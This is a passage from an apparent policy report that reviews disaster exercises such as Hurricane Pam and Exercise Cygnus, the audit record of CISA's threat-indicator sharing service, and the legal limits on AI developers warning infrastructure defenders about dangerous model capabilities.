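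Officials also knew which people would be hardest to help. A 2002 study for FEMA found that about 100,000 people in the New Orleans area had no transport. But when FEMA judged the proposed exercise too expensive, state officials cut pre-landfall evacuation from it, partly because other plans already covered evacuation. At a follow-up workshop in July 2005, participants reported that planning for buses to move people after the storm was less than 10% complete. The city had reserved buses but did not have enough qualified drivers. Participants drew up a timeline calling for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be ready 50 hours before landfall. When Katrina arrived a month later, no level of government had arranged these buses and drivers.

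Rescuers did use other parts of the draft. Under the "lily-pad" method, crews took people from flooded houses to the nearest dry ground, and a second group was to take them on to medical screening and shelter. *Medical Assistance*, another chapter of the Senate report, reports that the temporary medical sites devised in Pam screened tens of thousands of people. But because the buses were missing, many of the people crews left on dry ground were stranded there for days without food or water.

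The Senate's inquiry concluded that the Pam exercise had improved the response to Katrina, but that officials had failed to apply far too many of its lessons. Its report, *Hurricane Katrina*, also found that the plans were still incomplete when the storm hit. The House Select Committee's report, *A Failure of Initiative*, likewise found that officials had only partly carried out the lessons. FEMA had committed more than $1.5 million to the exercise by August 2005, yet it postponed a workshop in September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for travel.

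Another weakness of the Hurricane Pam exercise was that the most senior officials did not take part. Mark Wallace, who helped design it, told Senate investigators that the FEMA director, the governor of Louisiana and the mayor of New Orleans could have made binding agreements if they had attended. An AI developer's exercise would have the same problem if no participant had the authority to delay a launch.

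### Exercise Cygnus

British officials had three times as long to act on their findings. More than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus over three days in October 2016, including staff from 13 government departments, the health service, six prisons and eight local emergency partnerships. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) describes four simulated meetings of the government's crisis committee, set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths.

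The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and resources were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Their 22 detailed lessons included warnings that hospitals, social care and the services that handle the dead could not expand fast enough. They also noticed that officials relied on their memories of the mild 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of consulting the plans.

A ministerial committee discussed pandemic flu in February 2017 and created a board to act on the lessons, but the minutes do not mention the main conclusion. The committee never met again. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while civil servants prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him that "essentially everything was in hand".

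By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. Officials had drafted emergency legislation and done some work on managing excess deaths, but had not finished planning extra capacity for hospitals and social care. Scotland had done better, with eight of 22 recommendations incomplete when the pandemic struck. The counts cover different responsibilities, so they are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the amount of follow-up depends heavily on who is in charge of it.

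Ministers argued, reasonably, that the Brexit work also helped the response in 2020, because the government had hired about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to the pandemic. But the inquiry found that the board's work was already so late it would have missed its deadline even without Brexit.

The people who needed to act often did not have the findings. Only eight of 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships that plan for emergencies, took part in the exercise. The Local Government Association obtained the report in 2020, after another organisation had gone to court. Nurses' representatives and private care homes could not learn from it or suggest improvements. The inquiry concluded that Britain would have been "far better prepared" for Covid-19 if officials had properly acted on past exercises.

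### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran the Crimson Contagion exercises from January to August 2019. The series began with tabletop exercises and a seminar, and ended with a four-day functional exercise involving 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and the White House National Security Council. In the scenario, air travellers spread a new influenza virus from China. Planners expected it to make 110 million Americans ill and kill 586,000, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Government Exercise Warned of Pandemic Last Year* (2020).

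The *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) says that HHS had to lead the national response but had no mechanism for assigning tasks to other departments. HHS would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies, and did not have the money. American factories could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and other countries would be trying to buy the same goods.

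Communication was confused too. States did not know which channel to use to request information, and HHS and FEMA kept their information in separate systems. Both agencies sent briefings to the National Security Council, whose staff could not tell which was official. However, senior officials managed to run their meetings remotely, which they soon had to do in a real emergency.

The report's covering letter is dated December 9, 2019, so officials had only a few weeks to act on the final version before the first American Covid-19 case in January. They probably knew the main results earlier, since the Times mentions a draft from October. Five months was enough time for HHS to agree with FEMA on a single daily briefing, but not to build a mask industry. According to HuffPost, which also relied on the Times, the Trump administration took little action on many of the lessons. This press account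 is weaker evidence than the findings on Pam and Cygnus, which come from inquiries that questioned officials and read their internal documents.

HHS also told recipients to keep the report locked up and share it only with people who needed to know. The report became public in September 2020 through a freedom of information request.

### Rehearsing the wrong emergency

Another possible explanation for the poor response to Covid-19 is that officials had rehearsed the wrong emergency. Cygnus and Crimson Contagion simulated influenza pandemics, but Covid-19 is caused by a coronavirus. Cygnus also started in week seven of its simulated pandemic, so participants never had to try to stop the virus from spreading. The UK inquiry partly accepts this explanation. No British exercise before 2020 had included mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown, so officials had to invent much of the policy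 during the pandemic.

But British officials had also rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak. Exercise Alice, in February 2016, began with three patients who had Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) and grew to 50 cases with about 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its own MERS outbreak. They agreed on 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea, a diagnostic test that laboratories could scale up, and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation.

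The Department of Health did not assign the actions from Alice to anyone. Officials never completed the paper on South Korea or the plan for quarantine. Local authorities took no part in Alice, and their association learned of it only in 2022, through the inquiry. Officials had rehearsed a disease much closer to Covid-19 than the one in Cygnus, but they followed up Alice no better. But Alice simulated a small outbreak, so even a perfect follow-up would not have given Britain a tested plan for a pandemic.

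Many of the influenza findings would have applied to any severe epidemic, because care homes need staff and hospitals need masks whichever virus is spreading. Britain rehearsed for the wrong disease, which helps explain why it had no plan for a lockdown, but not why its work on social care was unfinished. In Louisiana, the buses did not arrive even though the exercise scenario was close to the real storm.

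These exercises look more prescient in hindsight than they were. An official reading HHS's report in 2019 could not have known which of its more than 30 findings would matter in 2020, and so which to tackle first. The British warnings are more convincing because the same weaknesses, such as those in testing and social care, had come up repeatedly in exercises since 2003.

### Why the repairs did not happen

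The most obvious cause was competition for staff and money. The Cabinet Office had had to reorder its work in response to at least 32 emergencies since 2009, according to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. An official who postpones pandemic planning to deal with a flood is probably making a reasonable choice, but if this happens repeatedly, the planning may never get done.

The inquiry also blamed bureaucracy, staff turnover and secrecy. Officials wrote long documents, used jargon that hid unfinished tasks, and moved to other jobs before the work was done. In the United States, several agencies require after-action reports on public health exercises, but the National Academies found no standard way to conduct the reviews. They also identified worries about legal liability as one barrier to insightful reviews.

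Britain's Covid Inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise and, within six months, a plan stating who will do what. The British government replied that it would aim for three months after its largest exercises but might need up to 12, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*.

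The UK held its next large exercise, Pegasus, on three days in September and October 2025. Ministers said that thousands of participants responded to a new enterovirus from a fictional island (Parallel Parliament (2025)). Earlier exercises had rehearsed influenza. A minister said in January 2026 that a fourth phase, on recovery, would take place that summer and the final report would come out the following winter, more than a year after the first three phases (Parallel Parliament (2026)). Officials used early findings before the final report, in the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in 2026.

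AI developers and defenders could avoid some of these problems by assigning each correction a person, a deadline and a budget before participants leave the exercise. They can fix a wrong phone number the same day, but buying spare infusion pumps for a hospital that has none requires funding.

### Confidence, practice and real performance

Case histories cannot show how officials would have coped without the exercises. Researchers need a comparison for that, and they must also decide which outcome to measure. Participants may feel more confident after an exercise, perform better in the next one, or perform better in a real emergency, but evidence for one of these outcomes does not establish the others.

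Confidence is the easiest effect of an exercise to measure. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a future emergency after an exercise about a respiratory pandemic. They may have been right, but they were judging themselves just after an event they had enjoyed or found useful. Hancock also felt reassured, although work on most of the lessons from Cygnus was unfinished. An exercise could even do some harm if it raises confidence more than preparedness.

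*What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina and colleagues, 2017) is a scoping review, which maps the existing research without necessarily combining its results into one estimate. A later review, *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, considered 86 studies from the first review and 353 results from a new search. Only 15 studies met its criteria, which included relevance to public health agencies. One of them describes 31 tabletop exercises that RAND researchers developed with American health departments. Its data came from participants' self-evaluations, debriefs and after-action reports. Such material can help organisers run better exercises, but it cannot establish how well participants would respond to a real outbreak.

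#### What debriefs add

The evidence is much better for debriefs, in which people discuss what they have just done. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants. Debriefs improved performance, with an average effect size of 0.67. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) combined 61 studies, covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. The average effect size was 0.79 across several measures of how well training had worked.

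These effect sizes are differences between two averages, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary. Suppose teams that don't hold a debrief take 60 minutes on average to get a warning to the right official, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes. An effect of 0.67 would cut the average to about 50 minutes, and one of 0.79 to about 48. If the times follow a bell curve, the average team that held a debrief would be faster than about 75% of the teams that didn't in the first case, and 79% in the second. Researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

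Debriefs bring a large benefit for little effort, so any exercise between a developer and a hospital should keep time for one, even if the scenario has to be shorter. But the studies of debriefs mainly test the value of discussing a task afterwards, not of simulating an emergency. Participants could also correct their own mistakes the next time they did a similar task. After Exercise Cygnus, by contrast, the people who saw that social care would be overwhelmed could not hire carers themselves and had to persuade ministers, who had other spending priorities.

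*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* distinguishes what staff learn by practising from what organisations find out about gaps in their plans. What staff learned seems to have carried over better to the response to Katrina. Rescue crews could use the lily-pad method because they understood it, even though the plan was unfinished. Planners also understood that 600 buses were needed, but knowing this did not provide any.

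#### Too few emergencies to count

Statistics on real emergencies are hard to get because large ones are rare. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* notes that the United States has spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002 but has little systematic data for comparing the programmes. Even if exercises raised the chance of a good response from 50% to 70%, researchers would need about 186 comparable emergencies, half of them in places that had held exercises, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard.

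Another approach is to ask people in places that have been through the same emergency. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, a study of exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, cites research linking regular exercises with a better response to public health threats. But well-run health departments may hold more exercises and also respond better for other reasons.

Participants in that study gave exercises their lowest rating for identifying important gaps. Participants in Pam and Cygnus did identify many gaps, but experts already knew about most of them. FEMA had counted the people without transport two years before Pam, and British officials had seen the same problems in one exercise after another. Exercises may be more useful for convincing people that a known problem is urgent than for discovering new ones. If so, an exercise's value depends heavily on whether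 the people who control funding attend.

### Whether people who have met cooperate better

The main argument for standing relationships is that people who already know each other will work together better in a crisis. Katrina provides some support for this. Wayne Fairley, a regional FEMA official who helped design the Pam exercise, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the workshops had laid "a groundwork of cooperation that had never existed before". He had an interest in saying so, but he had also worked in emergency management long enough to notice a difference. The House Select Committee found that FEMA, Louisiana and the military still had difficulty coordinating during the storm, though they might have done even worse if they hadn't already known each other.

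The most specific example is from Plaquemines Parish, near New Orleans, where Mike Ford moved the patients out of his three nursing homes before Katrina hit. The Select Committee attributes this largely to his close, long-standing working relationship with Jesse St. Amant, the parish's emergency director. At another nursing home, the decision not to evacuate led to preventable deaths.

This is better evidence for regular contact than for exercises, because the two men's relationship had developed over years of work, although St. Amant had also taken part in Pam. The case also resembles an early warning from an AI developer more closely than most disaster stories do. Ford made an expensive and risky move before any damage had occurred, partly because he trusted the person advising him. Still, this is one case, and the committee chose it because it was exceptional. Ford may have been cautious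 enough to have moved his patients anyway.

Countries that had held joint exercises also reported that these had improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, according to *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*. Like the Cyber Storm players who valued knowing each other, these countries were giving their own opinion. Their governments may already have been unusually friendly, and nobody compared them with similar countries whose officials had never met.

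A fair comparison would not cost much to organise. Tabletop exercises often have room for only a dozen people, so organisers could invite twice as many qualified applicants as they have places and choose who attends by lot. Six months later, a developer could send both groups the same unannounced test warning and measure how long each person took to reply and pass it to the right colleague. If attending helped as much as a debrief does in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's analysis, about 35 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Organisers could recruit that many within a year by running several small exercises, without waiting for a real emergency.

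## How much voluntary sharing programmes have carried: audits and surveys

A single test warning can measure how quickly a contact replies, but not whether organisations will keep sharing for years, as defenders need them to. The best public record of long-term sharing comes from Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that CISA has run since 2016. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, has reviewed it five times.

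### How Automated Indicator Sharing works

AIS participants exchange cyber threat indicators, which are technical signs of an attack, such as the internet address of a malicious server. They can also share defensive measures, such as a rule that blocks the server.

Suppose a bank's security software detects a phishing campaign. The software puts the sender's address into a standard machine-readable file and sends it to AIS. AIS checks the file for personal information, refers doubtful cases to a human reviewer, removes the bank's name and passes the file on. A hospital's software can then block the same sender without anyone there reading a report.

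Companies, government bodies at every level, ISACs and foreign partners can join the programme, according to CISA's *Cyber Threat Information Sharing (CTIS)*. Contributing is voluntary, and participants that send nothing still receive the public collection of indicators.

The record of AIS is a good guide to how many organisations contribute when sharing is free, anonymous and voluntary. AIS would still be a poor way to send most warnings about AI capabilities, because a firewall cannot act on a warning that a developer's next model can break into infusion pumps.

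### Many members and few contributors

The latest review is DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), by the inspector general's office. It gives these figures, apart from the volume for 2016, which comes from an earlier review:

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 0.2 million |
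| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The volume of sharing has tracked the number of participants only loosely. Half the participants left between 2020 and 2021, but volume fell by only 18%. The next year, participation fell by a tenth and volume fell by more than 90%. In 2024, 105 participants exchanged almost as much as 304 had in 2020.

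This happened because few participants contributed. Only 2 of 188 participants shared indicators through AIS in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018, according to DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020). The others only received them. This looks like the free-riding in the 2003 economic model, although some participants may have wanted to contribute but lacked the staff or software.

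The 2022 collapse was mostly due to one federal agency, which had been sending about 9 million indicators. The agency stopped sending them because of "unspecified security concerns", according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. The volume in the federal collection fell by 99%.

The recovery in 2024 was mostly due to one company, a cybersecurity platform that joined that March. It supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. The total of 10.3 million adds these collections together, so it probably counts most of the company's indicators twice. Without the company, the total would have been about 1.5 million, roughly 40% more than in 2023, whereas the reported total increased tenfold.

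Even the peak of 12 million indicators in 2020 is uncertain, because DHS OIG (2022) could not trace the figure to CISA's records. CISA had shut down its reporting tool in 2018 for lack of staff, and its employees needed a contractor's help to count the indicators.

An early warning system for AI would also inevitably depend on a handful of sources, because only a few developers build the most capable models. If one company withdrew, most of the warnings could disappear, a risk that would not be apparent from the number of members.

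### Why participants left

The inspector general mainly blames poor outreach. In 2017 and 2018, CISA had no staff working only on AIS. The programme manager spent half her time on the service in 2017 and a fifth in 2018, or about one day a week for 252 participants. In August 2021, AIS lost two contractor positions because the money had run out.

The inspector general recommended better outreach in 2017 and closed the recommendation in October 2018, after CISA held webinars and set up a steering committee. The 2020 and 2024 reviews again recommended more outreach, and CISA had not fully carried out the 2024 recommendation as of September 2025.

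Outreach may well bring in members, but it is less clear that it brings in contributors. While CISA was running its webinars, AIS gained 64 participants and only seven contributors. CISA also credited outreach for the rise in volume in 2020, but the auditors could not verify that figure.

Some participants may have left because they could get the same information elsewhere. ISACs and commercial security products pass on AIS indicators, so the service reaches more organisations than the table shows. One of the Treasury's security centres chose to receive them through a commercial product, according to IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines reviews by the inspectors general of seven departments and agencies. Users of another DHS platform, the Homeland Security Information Network, often prefer their own systems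 or commercial ones. The network has 55,609 active account holders, but HSToday's *OIG* reports low usage. A developer should therefore ask hospitals which alerts they already read before building them a new portal.

AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each direct participant in 2024. The whole service costs about 50% more than the coordinator in the 2024 disclosure proposal would cost. CISA told the auditors that it had no immediate plans to close AIS, but would review its costs and benefits by June 2026. It also planned to connect AIS to a new platform that brings its threat information services together. CISA's *Enabling Threat-Informed Cybersecurity* describes this platform.

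### What participants received

For the 2020 review, auditors asked 17 participants about the quality of the indicators. Eleven said the indicators lacked the context needed to decide what to do, and only five called the service effective or helpful. Six of the seven private participants were dissatisfied.

For example, a hospital might receive an internet address with no explanation. If attackers used it yesterday to break into hospitals, the security team should block it immediately. If they abandoned it in the spring and a medical supplier now uses it, blocking it could interrupt deliveries. The hospital has to do its own research on the address, and it may have thousands of others to check.

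AIS has also sent out false alarms. Private users found that the public feed had flagged some addresses and files known to be harmless. CISA responded by improving a list of safe items that AIS should never send. In March 2022 it began introducing a new version of the service, with more room for context and a score for how likely an indicator is to be malicious. An audit covering 2023 and 2024 found that the Commerce Department was still complaining about missing context.

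The latest feedback from users, in 2025, looks much better, but it comes from only 10 of the 135 participants the auditors contacted. All 10 found AIS useful, and none was a federal agency. Organisations that had stopped looking at the feed would have had little reason to reply.

The joint report of December 2025 is also fairly positive, finding that agencies' information sharing was generally timely and adequate and had improved. For DHS, however, auditors checked the timeliness of 34 indicators out of more than 11 million. If one indicator in 20 were late, a random sample of 34 would include no late ones about 17% of the time. The report also records that a Treasury security centre received information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers had been active.

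Companies told CISA that the number of indicators bothered them less than the difficulty of finding the ones relevant to their industry. Some of their security devices can store only a limited number of indicators, so the companies ignore unsorted feeds. AI developers could avoid this problem fairly easily, since they would send far fewer warnings and could say in the first line of each one which equipment it concerns.

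### CISA's industry partnership

CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) relies much more on people. Since 2021 it has brought companies, agencies and foreign governments together to plan for threats and respond to major incidents. It ran the 2024 AI exercises, and CISA wrote its AI playbook for the partnership.

The partnership had problems even before CISA's recent cuts. Some members found the exchange of information one-sided, and in 2024 CISA's advisory committee of outside experts recommended that the partnership focus more clearly on operational work and set clearer criteria for membership. These complaints are reasonable, because the partnership has both planned for long-term risks and coordinated responses to attacks in progress. A company that joins for one of these purposes may see little value in meetings about the other.

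Staffing then became a much larger problem. In July 2025, a contract expired before DHS had approved its renewal, and the number of contractors the JCDC had from one firm fell from more than 100 to about 10, according to people who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive. The contractors had written memos, arranged meetings and helped manage relations with other agencies. A few federal employees were left to deal with more than 100 agencies. If there were four of them and each agency needed half a day a month, they would have less than half of their time left for companies.

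Other parts of CISA that worked with industry also shrank. A member of Congress said at an April 2026 hearing that the agency had lost about a third of its workforce in a year, according to PYMNTS's *Cyber Experts Say DHS Funding Cuts Have Stalled Security*. Security Management's *CISA’s Effectiveness Erodes* cites a report that almost everyone in the Stakeholder Engagement Division, which handles partnerships, had been laid off.

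The administration's budget proposal that month would have cut CISA from about 3,700 employees to 2,600, with most of the losses again in stakeholder engagement, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. The proposal gave priority to defending federal networks. Earlier, in January, a congressional funding bill would instead have required CISA to keep enough staff for its legal duties, including at least one cybersecurity adviser for each state, according to Nextgov's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026).

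Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025) reports that in March 2025 DHS had also ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a forum for companies and officials. CISA had used one of the council's working groups to discuss threat sharing with companies and state officials.

By autumn 2026, CISA was still trying to recover from the cuts, and its strategy for the next four years promised deeper partnerships (Geller (2026), *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). In early November, its acting director, Nick Andersen, told senior staff to focus on risky connections between different kinds of infrastructure, among other priorities (Geller (2026), *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*). But CISA had no visible part in the White House's new AI security task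 force (Geller (2026), *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). The JCDC's current staffing is not public, so it is hard to say how much of its former work it can still do.

A developer that met officials at the 2024 exercises has probably lost more than a third of its contacts at CISA, because the people who attend such exercises tend to work in the units that shrank most.

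Companies can replace some of what CISA did. In May 2026, infrastructure operators launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, whose main goal is to change how the US plans for a major cyber crisis (Geller (2026), *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*). But Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry sharing body, pointed out in Risk Management Magazine's *The Impact of Federal Budget Cuts on Cyber Defenses* (2025) that companies would have difficulty obtaining some of the information that the government collects. The FBI and the NSA, for example, hear about attacks on many victims who would never tell one another.

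### Trust, effort and borrowed staff

Audits reveal more about a service than about the people who decide whether to use it. *To share or not to share* (Mermoud et al., 2019) studies those people, using questionnaire replies from 262 members of a Swiss government centre through which operators of critical infrastructure exchange security information. The questions covered, among other things, trust in other members, whether members expected something in return, and how much effort sharing took. The researchers compared the answers with how often and how intensively members shared.

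They found statistically significant links between people's attitudes and their sharing, so better software alone is unlikely to fix a programme like AIS. But a one-time survey cannot show which came first. Members who trust each other may share more, or sharing may have built their trust. Respondents had also already joined a sharing centre, so they may be more willing to share than the average security manager.

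The UK National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC) Industry 100 scheme, which began in 2017, relies almost entirely on staff whom companies lend to the centre part-time and continue to pay. A bank engineer might spend one day a week at the NCSC, where officials can ask whether a draft warning would make sense to a bank.

The 2022 audit found that smaller agencies and companies could describe a threat in an email but lacked the staff or technology to convert it into the format that AIS requires. Secondments could solve this problem, because a seconded colleague can read the email or ask the sender what it means.

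The scheme also has limits. If an engineer costs a company £100,000 a year, seconding them for one day a week costs it £20,000, which a large bank can afford more easily than a small hospital. Someone on secondment may also learn about a competitor's weaknesses, so they need clear rules about what they can share with their employer. The public evidence that the scheme works is mainly descriptions and participants' own accounts, so it is much weaker than the evidence that AIS has struggled. Australia's review of the Medicare breach recommended exploring secondments with AI companies, which would be a good chance to measure whether secondments speed up warnings.

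### The agreement between AI developers

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about the risks of advanced AI. The agreement covers flaws that let people get around a model's safeguards, threats to the models such as unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause serious harm.

Because the agreement covers capabilities, it is more relevant to early warning than AIS or CISA's playbook. A member whose new model could write exploits far better than its last could tell the others, who could test their own models for the same skill and tighten safeguards before launch. The members are also few enough to know each other and all run similar tests, so they would need less explanation of a warning than a water utility would.

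The announcement described what members could share but didn't report what they had shared. Members might use the agreement every week, or it might resemble AIS in 2017, which had 188 participants and two contributors. The Forum could settle this by publishing three figures each year, none of which would help an attacker: the number of warnings sent, the number of members that sent one, and the number of warnings that led another member to change something.

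Even an active agreement would reach few defenders outside the AI industry, unless members passed the warnings on.

### Which obstacles have the best evidence

Lack of staff is probably the best-supported obstacle, because the auditors could see for themselves that AIS had no dedicated employees and had lost contractors. Small organisations also lacked the staff to prepare their information for AIS.

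Poor return on the effort is almost as prominent a problem. In repeated reviews, users complained that the information they received lacked context, and the Energy Department reported "information-sharing fatigue" among its industry partners. People who get little from a feed have less reason to contribute to it, although the audits do not establish how many held back for that reason.

The evidence of over-classification is also strong, partly because the agencies admit it. Treasury officials said that threat information from other agencies usually arrived classified, which made it much less useful, and that declassifying it often removed its context. The Commerce and Justice departments had no way to move indicators from classified systems to the unclassified ones that needed protecting. CISA shared 2,315 classified indicators with a small number of infrastructure companies in 2023 and none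 in 2024, because it had concluded that sharing them cost more than the successes were worth.

This obstacle mostly affects information from the government. A developer's own test results start out unclassified, so a developer that discovers a dangerous capability can warn a hospital before anyone classifies the finding.

The largest single loss of information in the AIS record came in 2022, when the federal agency stopped sharing out of distrust. This is only one case, and the agency's concerns may have been justified. But other federal agencies have also hesitated to share with a wide audience, particularly one that includes foreign participants. These agencies had no customers to lose, so commercial fears cannot explain their reluctance.

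The evidence on fear for reputation is more indirect. The Justice Department told auditors that some companies expect cooperation with law enforcement to hurt their business or bring trouble with regulators. This is a secondhand account of what companies believe, and auditors did not measure how many held back. Senior prosecutors could not recall ever using information shared under the 2015 Act as evidence, so at least the fear of that use seems exaggerated. Companies most afraid of exposure are unlikely to volunteer for an auditor's interview, so the obstacle could be larger than it looks.

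#### Remedies that have had a test

Free access and anonymity are popular remedies for low participation, and AIS has long offered both. It has never charged for the service, and it removes contributors' names before passing on their indicators. Both measures probably help, but hardly anyone contributed in the early years. Anonymity alone is unlikely to change the mind of an AI developer that hesitates to warn a utility.

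Making sharing automatic had the largest measured effect of any change. The platform that joined in 2024 passes on indicators as its customers contribute data, so nobody has to decide each time whether to tell the government. That connection increased the volume in AIS several times. The increase did not establish that the indicators were of good quality, and the platform could leave as suddenly as the federal agency did.

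Better targeting is promising but less well tested. In May 2024, the Treasury launched a feed that collects threat information specifically for financial institutions and so addresses companies' complaints about unsorted data. The joint report describes the feed's purpose but does not cover whether banks have blocked more attacks with it.

AI developers could combine automatic sharing with better targeting. When a model passes a set threshold in a test, the testing software could draft a warning and send it to the employee responsible for the relevant defenders, who would have to send it on or record why not by a deadline. Someone would still have to check the result and remove details that could help an attacker. But the company would no longer fail to send a warning just because everyone was busy, as probably happens in most companies today.

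## Legal obstacles to sharing and the case for mandatory reporting

A developer's lawyers may delay a warning even when its staff draft it in time. Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model on the software that controls turbines and switches in power stations. The model finds 14 flaws in one widely used product and does almost as well on two others. The developer wants to tell a power company, a rival AI laboratory and CISA. Its draft warning covers the flaws, the model's ability to find more like them, and the planned launch in ten weeks.

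No general American law forbids a company to tell the truth about its own product, so the developer could probably send most of this information today. Its lawyers will consider what might follow, such as a lawsuit, a journalist's request for the records or a regulator's investigation. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that experts who advised the Government Accountability Office (GAO) see uncertainty about liability as a key reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools.

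### What the 2015 Act protects

Congress passed the 2015 Act to address these worries in cybersecurity. Companies may share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with the government and one another after removing personal information. In return, they get immunity from antitrust law, protection from lawsuits and exemption from federal and state disclosure laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Regulators also cannot use the information in proceedings against the company that shared it, according to *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

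The protection from lawsuits covers only the act of sharing. If attackers later used the model to black out a city, the victims could still sue the developer for releasing it. The warning might even help their case by proving that the developer knew about the danger. But a jury would probably think worse of a developer that knew and told nobody.

A company that shares information with the government is generally shielded from lawsuits only if its report goes through the process that DHS set up and CISA runs. But the developer's usual contact may well be at CAISI, which belongs to the Commerce Department, and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse belongs to the Treasury. A cautious lawyer would want the report to go through CISA's official channel even if the developer knows someone more helpful elsewhere.

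### Whether a capability counts

The Act defines an indicator as information needed to describe or identify, among other things, a security vulnerability or a method of exploiting one. Information about the 14 flaws clearly fits. Flaws in power station software should be covered because the Act's definition of an information system names industrial control systems, although the Congressional Research Service lists operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment, among the things the definitions do not explicitly cover.

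The model's general ability to find flaws is harder to classify. A lawyer could argue that the Act covers it under the definition's catch-all, which includes any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat. If attackers will soon use models like this one, what such a model can do is arguably an attribute of the threat. A more cautious lawyer would reply that the Act defines a threat as an action on or through an information system, and nobody has yet attacked anything with the model, which is still in the laboratory.

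Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance thinks there is a good argument that the Act's definitions cover much of what AI requires, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He would still like Congress to update them to cover, for example, distillation attacks, in which a competitor copies a model's abilities by training on that model's answers. CNAS points out that companies do not know which AI matters the Act covers, and that DHS did not mention AI when it updated its guidance in November 2025. A House bill to renew the Act would make only minor changes for AI, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025).

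The developer can partly avoid the problem by reporting the capability together with the flaws. If it sends CISA all 14 flaws and explains how the model found them, most of the message describes vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them. This works only after the model has found specific flaws. It does not work for biology, because a warning that a model can help a novice produce a pathogen describes no software flaw and falls outside the Act.

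### A law that keeps expiring

Congress originally set the Act to expire after ten years and has since renewed it for months at a time. The protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026. The next extension lasted until the end of September, and a stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). As of early December 2026, the Act is in force but will expire within days unless Congress extends it again.

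The Act will protect the qualifying parts of the developer's warning if the developer sends it on December 10, but may not if its lawyers need until December 12, because the protections do not apply to new sharing during a lapse. After the Act first expired, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) told companies to check immediately whether they could keep exchanging information.

The House's defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate's version would not. In *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, Starks (2026) reports that 35 business groups asked the negotiators on November 1 to keep the House's provision. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal. He also wants Congress to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, an issue that has little to do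 with sharing threat information.

People who follow the Act disagree about how much the lapses matter. CNAS quotes a legislative staffer who expected expiry to cut the flow of threat information by 80% to 90%. Daniel, who co-wrote the CNAS article, told Roll Call in October that sharing had not changed much without a long-term extension, although the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting. Daniel's view deserves more weight because it is based on watching companies share, while the staffer's was a forecast. But the Act has lapsed for only about 45 days in total, and companies with signed agreements may have carried on sharing. The uncertainty might still deter newcomers, such as an AI developer that has never warned a power company.

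### Warning a rival

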